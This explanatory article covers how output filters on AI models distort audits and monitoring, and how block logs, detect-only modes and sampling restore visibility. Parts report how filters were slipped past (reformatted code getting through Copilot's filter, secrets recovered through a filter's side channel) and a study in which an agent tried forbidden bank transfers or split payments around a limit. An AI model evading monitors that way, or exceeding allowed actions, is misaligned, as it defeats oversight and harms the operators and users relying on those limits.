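# Output filters on AI models and what they do to audits and monitoring

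## Where a filter sits and what each detector can read

An output filter is software that checks what an AI model has written and blocks, edits or replaces it before the user receives it. Companies run these filters on chatbots and coding assistants to stop copied books and articles, abusive replies, and private data such as phone numbers and passwords. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes programmers' code, has an optional filter. According to *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024), it compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, with public code on GitHub, and withholds the suggestion if it finds a match or near match.

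Such a filter leaves the model itself unchanged. A model that could recite a page of a novel before the filter was added can still recite it, but the page no longer reaches anyone. This makes it harder to find out what the model contains. Auditors examine a model or product at a particular time, and monitors (people or programs) watch it in daily use. Both rely heavily on visible failures, which they find with detectors, meaning any tests that read something and return a verdict. When a filter hides the failures, some detectors can no longer detect them, others work as before, and a few gain a signal that exists only because of the filter. The central problem in auditing a filtered product is working out which detectors fall into each group, and much of the answer depends on where between prompt and reply a detector takes its reading.

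### From prompt to delivered output

A language model works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. Many readers would guess that "foolishness" follows "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", and a good model should also give that word a high probability.

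The software generates text by repeating this step. It picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model on the longer sequence. It can always pick the most probable token, but many systems draw at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can give different replies. The usual notation for the model's estimate is $\Pr(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$, the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. Multiplying the estimates for every token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage.

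The estimates come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the training text more probable. The weights mostly capture general patterns of language, but sometimes they store a particular passage. The Copyright Office cites a test on Meta's Llama 3 with Noam Chomsky's deliberately meaningless sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word more than 90%. General knowledge of English would hardly produce such high probabilities for nonsense, so the sentence must have been in the training text.

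*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorization as occurring when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. Memorization happens during training, and a copied passage in a reply is a symptom of it, so blocking the passage does not undo the memorization.

Users usually reach a model through a system that also includes a system prompt (instructions that the operator adds to each conversation), search tools, filters and an interface. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) puts the distinction between model and system in a form that is useful for auditing. The model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a raw output $y = f(x)$. An output filter is a second function that takes $y$ and returns the delivered output $y'$,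 which may be the same text, an edited text or nothing. Running the filter can change the result of a test of $y'$, but not of a test of $f$.

A system's output can also make it look as if the model memorized text that it did not. Many systems fetch documents from the web or a database and give them to the model along with the user's question, and Wei and colleagues point out that a system can copy from those documents too. A private phone number in a reply may come from a page the system fetched a second earlier and not be stored in the model's weights at all.

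### Four ways to suppress a symptom

An operator who wants to stop a model from reciting something has four broad options. People often call all of them "filtering" or "guardrails", but each leaves different things for a detector to read.

**Blocking finished text.** Separate software inspects the model's finished reply before delivery, as Copilot's filter does. The software may look for exact matches or patterns, or it may be a trained classifier with its own error rate. This kind of filter doesn't change the model's weights, probabilities or raw output.

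**Constraining each token.** Some filters act while the model is still generating text. In MemFree, a method that Wei and colleagues tested, the software checks whether the token the model has just chosen would complete a run of words on a blocklist. If so, it tries the next-ranked token, and repeats this until it finds one that completes no match. This changes neither the weights nor the model's estimate at the moment of the check, but the text continues from the substitute, so every later estimate depends on it. No complete raw output is ever produced, so anyone who wants one has to switch the constraint off and run the prompt again.

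**Instructing the model.** The operator adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to reproduce, say, song lyrics. This also leaves the weights unchanged, but it changes the probabilities, because each one depends on the earlier tokens, which now include the instruction. Removing the line restores the old probabilities. An auditor who reads probabilities through the finished product is therefore measuring the model together with its instructions, and may not know what those instructions are.

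**Changing the weights.** Post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests, can make an unwanted output less likely. So can "unlearning", a family of methods meant to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain data. Of the four options, only this one alters the model. (An operator can also use a filter's verdicts as a training signal, and then what began as an outside filter ends up in the weights.)

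Changing a model's weights does not necessarily remove what it learned from particular data, however. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) distinguish two aims of "unlearning": removing the influence of particular data from the parameters, and suppressing certain outputs. The reference method for removal is to train a new model without the data, which is often prohibitively expensive. Most methods for generative models aim only at suppression, and they don't guarantee that the model could never produce the text. Even full retraining doesn't guarantee this. In their example, a model that has never seen a given phone number may still produce it because it has seen many others.

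Wei and colleagues tested examples of the last three options in 2024. System prompts and MemFree reduced copying without ending it, while unlearning reduced copying but also significantly reduced the model's knowledge of facts in the blocked texts. These results are from older models, but the difference in what each method acts on does not depend on the model's age.

### Five places to read

A detector can take readings at five places. The table shows who can normally reach each one and what happens there when an operator filters finished text. A "rightsholder" is the owner of a work that may be in the training data.

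| Reading point | Who normally has access | Does the filter change what is there? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations (the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing a text) | The developer; a contracted auditor with deep access; users and rightsholders only if the developer has published the weights | No |
| Token probabilities | The developer; a contracted auditor by agreement; users and rightsholders only if the operator exposes them or the weights are public | No |
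| Raw output | The developer; a contracted auditor if the operator switches the filter off; users and rightsholders only if the weights are public | No |
| Delivered output | Developer, auditor, user and rightsholder | Yes |
| Block log (the record of what the filter stopped, and why) | The operator, often also the developer; a contracted auditor by agreement; normally neither users nor rightsholders | The filter creates it |

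When a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can read the top three rows, because a filter that a company runs on its own servers does not come with the download. The Copyright Office's 2025 report cites a figure from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, showing that people had downloaded the weights of one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a month.

When a model stays on a company's servers, auditors have to negotiate access to it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. The paper criticizes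 black-box audits partly because the auditor cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system.

Two auditors can both report "black-box access" when one read raw output and the other read delivered output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) lists the ability to switch off the safety classifiers under black-box access, since the evaluator still sees only text. It puts the classifiers' individual verdicts, which are close to a block log, under grey-box access. Readers therefore need to know whether the filter was on to judge what either audit could have detected. The paper also notes cases in which developers reported only results with safeguards applied, which can make a system look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them.

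Developers do have reasons to withhold some information. Token probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and architecture, and leaked details of a classifier's weak spots would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably manage these risks.

Delivered output is still useful to auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That reasoning holds for an audit of what users of the product will encounter, but not for one of what the model would do behind a different filter or none. Rightsholders often care about both questions and have trouble answering either. Cooper and Grimmelmann contrast chatbots with YouTube, where videos and view counts are public, so outsiders can estimate how much infringing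 material there is and how often people watch it. Chatbot conversations are private, and the companies hold most of the evidence about them.

A detector can also work by reading a model's activations. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a small classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the 4,096 numbers that Llama-3.1-8B's final layer computed at the prompt's last token. On three test sets, it reached F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with 100% perfect) of 99%, 83% and 84%. The researchers had left prompts that disguise their intent out of the first set, so the 99% gives little indication of how the classifier would do against a determined attacker. The classifier also doesn't detect memorized text, but an output filter can't interfere with it because it reads the activations before the model writes anything.

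### One phone number, read five times

Suppose a sailing club printed its treasurer's private phone number, 555-0142, in a newsletter that many websites copied, and a model memorized the number in training. The operator installs a filter that replaces any text formatted like a phone number with "REDACTED".

The *weights* contain the number only in the sense that the model can reproduce it. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model, unlike a database, has no entry to find and delete. A detector at this level therefore has to infer the number's presence from how the model processes text, and the filter doesn't affect that inference.

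*Token probabilities* are much easier to interpret. An auditor supplies a sentence from the newsletter up to "555-" and reads the probabilities the model assigns to the number's last four digits. If each digit is one token, a model with no trace of the number would give each correct digit a probability of around 1 in 10, or 1 in 10,000 for all four. This model gives each correct digit 0.9, so the probability of all four is $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. The filter does not change these probabilities, and perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, combines them into a single score. However, the auditor can only test for a number they already have.

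A developer searching *raw output* needs to know less in advance. If the software samples tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, the treasurer's number follows that sentence about two times in three. A developer who keeps the unfiltered replies can search them for anything that looks like a phone number.

The number never appears in the *delivered output*, so an auditor who counts leaked numbers records zero, just as they would for a model that had never seen the newsletter. The word REDACTED is a weak clue at best, because models also make up phone numbers and this filter removes those too. Even that clue would disappear if the operator silently dropped the whole sentence. Although the number's appearance would have proved that the system can emit it, its absence proves nothing about the model.

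The *block log* records that the phone-number rule fired. If the operator also stores the blocked text, staff can compare it with the newsletter and discover that the model memorized the number. The rule's name alone doesn't let them tell a memorized number from an invented one. However, storing the text puts another copy of the treasurer's number in the log.

Suppose the filter instead redacts only numbers that occur in the training data. Made-up numbers now pass, so a redaction is evidence of what the model trained on, and anyone with an account can see it. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that this is a practical concern when they inferred from the behavior of Copilot's filter that the collection of Copilot's training data had ended around October 2021. In a separate experiment, they put 1,000 private cryptographic keys on the blocklist of a filter around GPT-Neo, a family of openly available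 models, and recovered about 90% of them through the filtered system. The models had never trained on those keys, which were stored only in the filter.

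## How a filter changes a measured failure rate, and what its log restores

Audits of deployed systems usually aim at a rate: out of every thousand replies, how many copy a book, insult the user or leak a password? A filter lowers that rate by an amount that depends on how many failures it catches. Let $p$ be the share of raw outputs that are failures and $r$ the filter's recall, the share of those failures that it blocks. The rest get through, so the rate that users and outside auditors can observe is

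$$v = p(1-r).$$

This counts a blocked reply as a harmless one, because the user normally gets a refusal or an error message in its place.

Suppose one raw output in a thousand is a failure ($p$ = 0.1%) and the filter catches 95% of failures. The visible rate is then 0.005%, or one in 20,000. An auditor who reads 10,000 raw outputs should expect about 10 failures and will almost certainly find at least one. In 10,000 delivered outputs, the expected number is 0.5, and the chance of finding none is $(1 - 0.00005)^{10{,}000}$, or about 61%, even for an auditor who recognizes every failure.

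The auditor needs to sample about $3/v$ outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That is about 3,000 raw outputs or 60,000 delivered ones. A filter with recall $r$ multiplies the required sample size by $1/(1-r)$, which is 20 for this filter and would be 100 for one with 99% recall.

### What delivered output leaves open

By reading enough outputs, an auditor can measure $v$ as precisely as they like, but they can't work out $p$ from $v$ alone, because many combinations of model and filter produce the same visible rate. Each row below is a combination that produces one failure in 20,000 delivered outputs.

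| Filter's recall | Share of raw outputs that are failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 0.1% |
| 99.5% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

However much delivered output an auditor examines, it cannot show whether the model rarely fails and has no filter or fails half the time behind an excellent filter. Similarly, if the visible failure rate halves after an update, the model may be failing half as often, or the filter may be missing half as large a share of its failures.

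An auditor who knows $r$ can solve for the true rate, $p = v/(1-r)$. But a recall figure measured on one kind of material may be badly wrong for another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a widely available classifier, blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The test screened users' questions, not the model's replies. If an output filter had 46% recall and an auditor assumed 95%, the auditor would overestimate $p$ about elevenfold. With very good filters, even a one-point error can double the estimate, as when an auditor assumes 99% recall and the true figure is 98%.

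A count of zero is even harder to interpret. When an auditor finds no failures in $n$ outputs, the 95% upper limit on the visible rate is about $3/n$, so a clean sample of 10,000 is compatible with a visible rate of up to 0.03%. The true rate $p$ could then be as high as 0.6% if the filter's recall is 95%, or 3% if it is 99%. If nobody knows the recall, the sample sets no useful upper limit on $p$.

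Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a real case of an uninformative zero. They studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, together with the automatic gate that decides whether each of its conversations passes. In 100 generated test conversations the gate flagged none, while human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. This gate only reported problems and didn't hide them from users, but the statistics are the same. The usual way to correct an imperfect detector's count is the Rogan–Gladen formula,

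$$\hat{p} = \frac{m - f}{s - f},$$

where $m$ is the share of outputs that the detector flags, $s$ its recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. When $m$ is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the truth is. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a silent gate puts no bound on the true rate unless someone labels the data independently.

### Fewer failures, just as many false alarms

With 60,000 outputs to check, most auditors run a detector and read only what it flags, so they care about the detector's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. A filter lowers precision even if the detector works as well as before.

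The middle columns below show what a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate finds in a million outputs from the example above, if its misses are independent of the filter's. The last column is for a detector with the same false-alarm rate that tends to miss some of the same kinds of failures as the filter, and catches only half of the failures the filter let through.

| Per million outputs | Raw output | Delivered output | Delivered output, shared blind spots |
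|---|---|---|---|
| Failures present | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Failures flagged | 900 | 45 | 25 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 47% | 4% | 2% |

Reviewers read about two alarms for each failure they find in raw output, but 23 for each failure they find in delivered output. The ratio rises because the filter has removed most of the failures but almost none of the harmless outputs that set off the detector.

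The total alarm rate also understates the improvement. It falls by less than half, from about 0.19% of outputs to 0.10%, while the failures reaching users fall by 95%. In principle the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for this, but the auditor would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 0.105% and the auditor used 0.1%, the corrected estimate of the delivered failure rate would be about twice the true one.

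Pinterest has met the same problem in estimating what share of views go to posts that break its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when 0.1% of views go to such posts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. When violations are rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than misses do, so Pinterest tunes its AI labeler mainly to avoid false alarms.

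The table's last column matters because a detector's advertised recall is an average over all failures, but delivered output contains only the failures that got past the filter. In the extreme case, an auditor who uses the operator's own classifier and threshold will catch none of them.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much of this overlap occurs in practice. The study used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, of which 560 were dangerous and should be blocked. Four AI judges (language models asked for a verdict) and a layer of 174 pattern-matching rules assessed them. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but both missed 29 of the 560, or 5.2%. Of the 59 dangerous actions that one judge let through, the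 other caught only 30, or 51%, compared with about 90% of all dangerous actions. The rule layer, which missed 13.4% of all dangerous actions, caught 52 of the 59 that got past one of those judges, about as many as we would expect if its misses were unrelated to the judge's.

Choosing a judge from another company helped little. Some of the overlap may reflect hard cases, which any detector would tend to miss. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty and the definition of a miss. An auditor loses the same recall whatever the cause. A detector can also perform poorly even if its misses are unrelated to those of the other layers. On a set of cloud-computing actions that the rules weren't written for, the rule layer missed 53%. Yang didn't test an attacker who adapts to the checks, and such an attacker could look for actions that every layer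 misses.

### Sampling both sides of the filter

An operator who keeps a block log can avoid most of this guesswork, because the log shows where the hidden failures went. Suppose a system produced 1,000,000 outputs in a month and its filter blocked 2,000. Reviewers read 200 of the blocked outputs, chosen at random, and judge 160 to be real failures and 40 to be false alarms. They also read 5,000 of the 998,000 outputs that passed, and find 2 failures. Scaling up each group separately gives

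$$2{,}000 \times \frac{160}{200} + 998{,}000 \times \frac{2}{5{,}000} \approx 1{,}600 + 400 = 2{,}000.$$

The model's failure rate is therefore about 0.2%, and the filter blocked about 80% of the failures (its recall). An outsider with only the delivered outputs would have estimated a rate of 0.04%. Sampling the blocked and delivered outputs separately is important because a single random sample of 5,200 from the whole million would contain only about ten blocked outputs, too few to say much about them.

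The estimate is more precise for blocked failures than for passed ones. The 95% interval for blocked failures is roughly 1,480 to 1,700. The estimate for passed failures depends on just two failures, each representing about 200, and its interval is about 50 to 1,440. If we hold the blocked part at 1,600, the total is between about 1,650 and 3,040, and the filter's recall is between 53% and 97%. Even the lowest total in that range is about four times the estimate from delivered output alone. The log therefore lets us estimate the model's failure rate to within a factor of two, but the filter's quality remains quite uncertain.

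To narrow the interval, reviewers have to find more failures among the passed outputs, which is slow when only one in 2,500 is a failure. Pinterest's sampling method would help. It makes a post more likely to enter the sample if many people viewed it or if safety models gave it a high risk score, then weights each sampled post to correct for the unequal chances of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that, in production, using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for the same number of labels. The weights depend on the known chances of selection, not on the filter's threshold, so the estimates stay comparable when the company tightens or loosens enforcement. In a simulation with severely degraded risk scores, the estimates remained almost unbiased, but the intervals grew 63% wider.

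An AI operator could use its filter's scores in this way to sample passed outputs. But this would help least with the filter's worst blind spots, because failures there get low scores. The sample would rarely include them, and each one it did include would carry a large weight.

A log's usefulness also depends on what the operator stores in it. In a later set of 220 test conversations with the ordering agent, the gate again flagged nothing, but the AI judge behind it had written notes about a suspected bug in 125 of them. The judge's scoring form had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalization. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about mistakes with the shopping cart or order confirmation under "brand voice". The scores could not have triggered the gate in any case, because its designers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Reviewers could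 have found many of the problems from a log of the judge's notes, but not from a log of the gate's decisions, which would have been empty.

Operators should also record what happened after each verdict. Some filters can send a doubtful case to a human instead of blocking it. One of the judges in Yang's study often referred cases this way, and its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch but 9.8% if it didn't. The lower rate is right only if someone is there to review the referred cases.

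### Who decides what counts as a failure

The counts of 160 and 2 failures in the example are reviewers' judgments, and people miss failures too. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently check 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Although the reviewers were at least looking for the right thing, the failures they miss make the estimate too low.

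It takes less work to label outputs by a proxy, a quick stand-in for the real failure, such as the presence of a known phrase. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that even a perfect result against a proxy guarantees nothing about how well a filter detects the real failure. The proof concerns AUC, the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen harmless output, with ties counting half. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

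Imagine a filter whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a proxy label that marks every output scoring above 0.5 as a failure. The filter's AUC against the proxy is 1. Now suppose the proxy is right about a fraction $a$ of outputs, regardless of their scores, and wrong about the rest. A real failure then has a score in the upper half with probability $a$, and a harmless output has one in the lower half with probability $a$. The filter always ranks the two correctly if both of these hold, which happens with probability $a^2$. If both scores fall in the same half, which happens with probability $2a(1-a)$, it ranks them correctly half the time. In the remaining case it is always wrong. The real AUC is therefore

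$$a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2a(1-a) = a.$$

Since $a$ can take any value, the filter may be excellent, useless or exactly backwards while its result against the proxy stays perfect.

Proxies can still be useful. Xiao also shows that the two AUCs must be close if real failures and proxy failures have similar score distributions, and so do the outputs that each method labels harmless. Checking this requires labeling the same outputs both ways. For a block log, people would have to judge some of the outputs the proxy has labeled, for example by rating their toxicity.

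Xiao's experiment gives an idea of how far the two can diverge. DonkeyRail, a filter that measures how closely an AI agent's email copies earlier messages, had an AUC of 0.998 on a dataset whose labels matched the presence of a fixed phrase. Xiao instead counted an email as a failure if it made the next two agents in a chain carry out a planted instruction, and the filter's AUC at detecting these failures was 0.72. At its default threshold, it missed 8 of the 19 failures and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, mostly ones in which the user had asked for a quotation or a reused template. The emails also differed from those in the original dataset, so the change of label may not explain the whole drop.

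### Running a filter without blocking

Operators can also leave the filter on but stop it from acting. Delivered output is then the same as raw output, and each reply comes with the filter's verdict. Several cloud providers sell filters with this detect-only mode, mainly so that customers can test settings before launching a product.

Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers choose whether a filter blocks harmful content, masks personal details or only detects. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that in detect mode the filter takes no action but returns its findings in a trace, a technical record attached to the response. In the documentation's example, the strictest setting would block a text for violence even though the classifier has low confidence that the text is violent. A customer who sees this in the trace can choose a milder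 setting before any user is affected. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* introduced a separate tool that returns scores and never blocks anything itself. The customer's own software determines the response to each score, and a customer who stores the scores can later work out what a different threshold would have caught.

Microsoft offers two actions on its Foundry platform, "Annotate" and "Annotate and block". "Annotate" is available for models but not for agents, whose guardrails are still in preview. According to an early 2025 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, customers needed the company's approval to annotate without blocking, which would have prevented many outside auditors from using the option. Google's equivalent, Model Armor, has an "inspect only" mode, but Google Cloud's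 *Model Armor v1 API* lists blocking as the default. Google Cloud notes that customers using one of its integrations must turn on logging to see the results.

An auditor who can get detect-only mode sees both the text and the filter's verdict without access to the operator's log, and can tell whether a refusal came from the filter or from the model. The mode doesn't reveal the filter's misses, so someone still has to read a sample of the unflagged outputs, as in the worked example. It also lets failures reach whoever is using the system, so it is better suited to test traffic than to the public.

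### When nobody may read the outputs

Sampling a log requires someone to read it, but many companies promise business customers that no employee will look at their data. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman tried to judge a filter's decisions under that restriction. They trained or prompted a second model to predict, from a text and the filter's verdict on it, whether the verdict was correct. The second model learned from public, labeled datasets and could then run on private text without anyone reading it.

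They tested the idea on three openly available filters and 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary text, and always evaluated on a dataset the evaluator hadn't learned from. Averaged over the datasets, the filters missed between 46% and 59% of what they should have flagged. Someone who assumed every verdict was correct would have been right 58%, 68% or 69% of the time, depending on the filter. The best evaluators, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labeled examples, were right 84%, 79% and 83% of the time.

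The evaluators were also useful for ranking decisions. An operator willing to accept errors in 15% of the verdicts it left alone could use the best rankings to leave alone between 38% and 52% of all verdicts and send the rest to a stronger check. Estimating a failure rate, though, requires probabilities that are right on average, and these weren't. Even for the best-calibrated evaluator among those that gave probabilities, stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. Errors of that size would be far larger than a failure rate of 0.1% or 0.2%. Faulkner and colleagues also consider the method less useful for estimating a filter's overall accuracy.

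Some privacy rules forbid even a model from reading the text. For those cases, the researchers reduced each text to a noisy string of ones and zeros that preserves only its rough meaning. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the evaluator could then confirm less than 2% of two filters' decisions and 14% of the third's. An operator who wants a real estimate of $p$ therefore still needs some outputs that people are allowed to read, such as those from customers who have agreed to a review.

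### Attempts and completed actions

For an AI agent that can move money or delete files, a failure is an action, and a filter may stop it just before it happens. The raw rate then corresponds to how often the agent attempts something forbidden, and the visible rate to how often it succeeds. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured both in a simulated bank. The rules allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and prohibited splitting a larger sum into several payments. One version of the simulation blocked forbidden transfers, and another recorded them but let them go through.

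On requests that required some arithmetic, Meta's Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the blocked runs and completed one in 41% of the unblocked runs. When it had no tools and could only reply in text, it never proposed breaking the rules on the same requests.

Suppressed violations can't account for the whole gap between the two figures, although the researchers interpret it that way. The figures come from different runs, and nothing was blocked in the runs that gave the 41%. In one example in the paper, the agent was asked to move $2,000. It tried to send the whole amount in the blocked run but made two payments of $1,000 in the unblocked one, so its behavior differed from the start. It is also unclear how the 41% was calculated, because the paper's total of 1,500 runs implies 50 per condition, and 41% of 50 is not a whole number.

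The blocked runs alone show the hidden failures more clearly. The simulation assumed that the software recognized every forbidden transfer, so an auditor who checked only the account balances would have found no violations, but the log of blocked calls showed attempts in 82% of runs. Outside a simulation, an operator can get comparable figures by logging attempts and completions in the same runs. The operator should count both per task as well as per call, because an agent that retries after each block can generate a dozen log entries for one forbidden transfer.

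## Filters against copied text and leaked secrets

A filter meant to stop a model from copying needs a rule for what counts as a copy, and the simplest is an exact match with the training data. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that enforces this rule almost perfectly, then measured how much copied text still got past it. The models they used are old, and GitHub has since changed the one commercial filter they tested, but the results still matter for audits because many tests for memorization also count only exact matches.

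### Discarding replies and replacing tokens

A filter can search the training data for the model's finished reply and, if it finds a match, discard the reply and run the model again until it gets one that doesn't match. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring. It works badly when the model has memorized a passage very well. If the model reproduces the passage 99 times in 100, the software needs about 100 attempts on average to get anything else, and if the model always picks its most probable token, no number of attempts will help. A filter that compares whole replies also misses a reply that copies a paragraph and then continues with new text, because the reply as a whole does not appear in the training data.

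MemFree, the token-by-token filter described earlier, avoids both problems. It checks n-grams, or runs of $n$ tokens, and the researchers chose $n = 10$. If a token would complete a 10-gram from the training data, the software sets that token's probability to zero and chooses from the rest:

$$\Pr{}'(t \mid t_1,\dots,t_n) \propto \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } (t_{n-8},\dots,t_n,t)\in D\\ \Pr(t \mid t_1,\dots,t_n) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

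Here $D$ is the set of forbidden 10-grams. Because the check runs at every step, a reply can never contain one of them.

If $n$ is small, the filter blocks ordinary phrases, but if $n$ is large, it lets through short passages that are distinctive enough to count as copying. Even when $n$ is ten tokens, the filter blocks the sentence about the quick brown fox.

### How the filter searches 800 gigabytes

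The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, which was trained on the Pile, a public dataset of about 800 gigabytes. Searching that much text for every token would be far too slow, so they used a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a 10-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions. Each one converts the 10-gram into a position in the row that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a 10-gram, it computes the positions again and checks the bits. If any of them is zero, the 10-gram is not in the set, because adding it would have set that bit to one, so there are no false negatives. If all the bits are one, the 10-gram is probably in the set, but other entries may together have set those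 bits, so false positives occur.

For $N$ entries and a false-positive rate $f$, a Bloom filter needs

$$m = \frac{-N \ln f}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

bits and about $(m/N)\ln 2$ hash functions. At $f$ = 1%, that comes to roughly 9.6 bits per entry and seven hash functions, however long the entries are. The researchers' filter occupied 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion 10-grams, and a single processor core could make 10,000 lookups in 50 milliseconds.

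The filter was this small because it left out most of the Pile, storing only 10-grams that occur at least ten times. Models are much more likely to memorize repeated text. Storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out the rarer ones made little difference in the researchers' own test. Without the filter, the largest GPT-Neo model exactly recited more than 12,000 of the training passages they tried. With it, the model recited four, all of which were missing from the filter because they occur fewer than ten times in the Pile.

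However, those omissions matter more for privacy than the count suggests. The guarantee of no false negatives applies only to text in the filter, and this filter excluded anything that exists in just a few copies. It would therefore contain a famous speech but not a private letter that one website posted once.

At a 1% false positive rate, an original reply of 50 tokens has about a 40% chance ($1 - 0.99^{50}$) of at least one needless substitution. MemFree replaces only the flagged token, but a filter that discarded the whole reply would lose about two in five original replies of this length. MemFree also blocks real matches that nobody would object to. In BillSum, a collection of summarized US bills, 89% of the reference summaries contain at least one 10-gram that is in the filter, so a model using MemFree could not reproduce them exactly. The match is often part of the name of a law, such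 as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974.

### Near-copies

Ippolito and colleagues also tested GitHub Copilot with its option to block public code switched on. Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake when the request used the original code's style. When the request used different formatting or French variable names, Copilot completed the function in that style, and the filter didn't block it.

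Users could also get near-copies without trying to. When given ordinary excerpts from widely duplicated files, Copilot sometimes continued them with text that differed from the original in capitalization or spacing or contained small errors, and the filter let it through. The spacing result was surprising because GitHub's documentation said the filter ignored spacing. The researchers suspect the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

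The researchers counted a passage as a near-copy if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75. BLEU scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how many sequences of one to four words two texts share. In GPT-Neo's unfiltered output, up to twice as many passages met this threshold as matched the original exactly. The threshold is a matter of judgment. Every example above it that the researchers read was plainly memorized, and so were some below it, but they warn that human readers might not always agree with the score.

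Under MemFree, the similarity between the model's output and the original text stayed near 0.6 for models of every size, whereas without the filter it rose steeply with size. Ippolito and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, but a lot of the original wording can survive. Imagine that a model recites a 50-word passage and the filter replaces one word in every ten. The result contains no matching run of ten words, yet 45 of the 50 words are the same. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs are 45/50, 40/49, 35/48 and 30/47, and BLEU is their geometric mean:

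$$\left(\tfrac{45}{50}\cdot\tfrac{40}{49}\cdot\tfrac{35}{48}\cdot\tfrac{30}{47}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.76.$$

This text passes a ten-word filter and still counts as a near-copy. In practice, the model often continues with different text after a substitution, which lowers the average. But the researchers found some outputs in which the model returned to the original text immediately after each substitution, and many of these were lists of numbers.

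### What an exact-match audit reports

In a common test for memorization, an auditor gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether the continuation matches the original exactly. On GPT-Neo with the MemFree filter, this test finds only the four recitations that got past the filter, which would suggest the model had memorized almost nothing.

Knowing the filter's recall would not fix this. Recall for exact copies is about 99.97%, so an auditor could divide the number that got through by 0.0003 to estimate how many the model produced. But that estimate would not show how many of those passages still reached users with a few words changed, because the audit defines copying the same way the filter does and misses the same altered copies.

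A similarity score such as BLEU catches more copied text, if the auditor has the original. Reporting the whole range of scores is safer than counting those above a threshold, because an average of 0.6 falls below the researchers' own cutoff of 0.75 and could look like a clean result. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can run likelihood tests on them directly.

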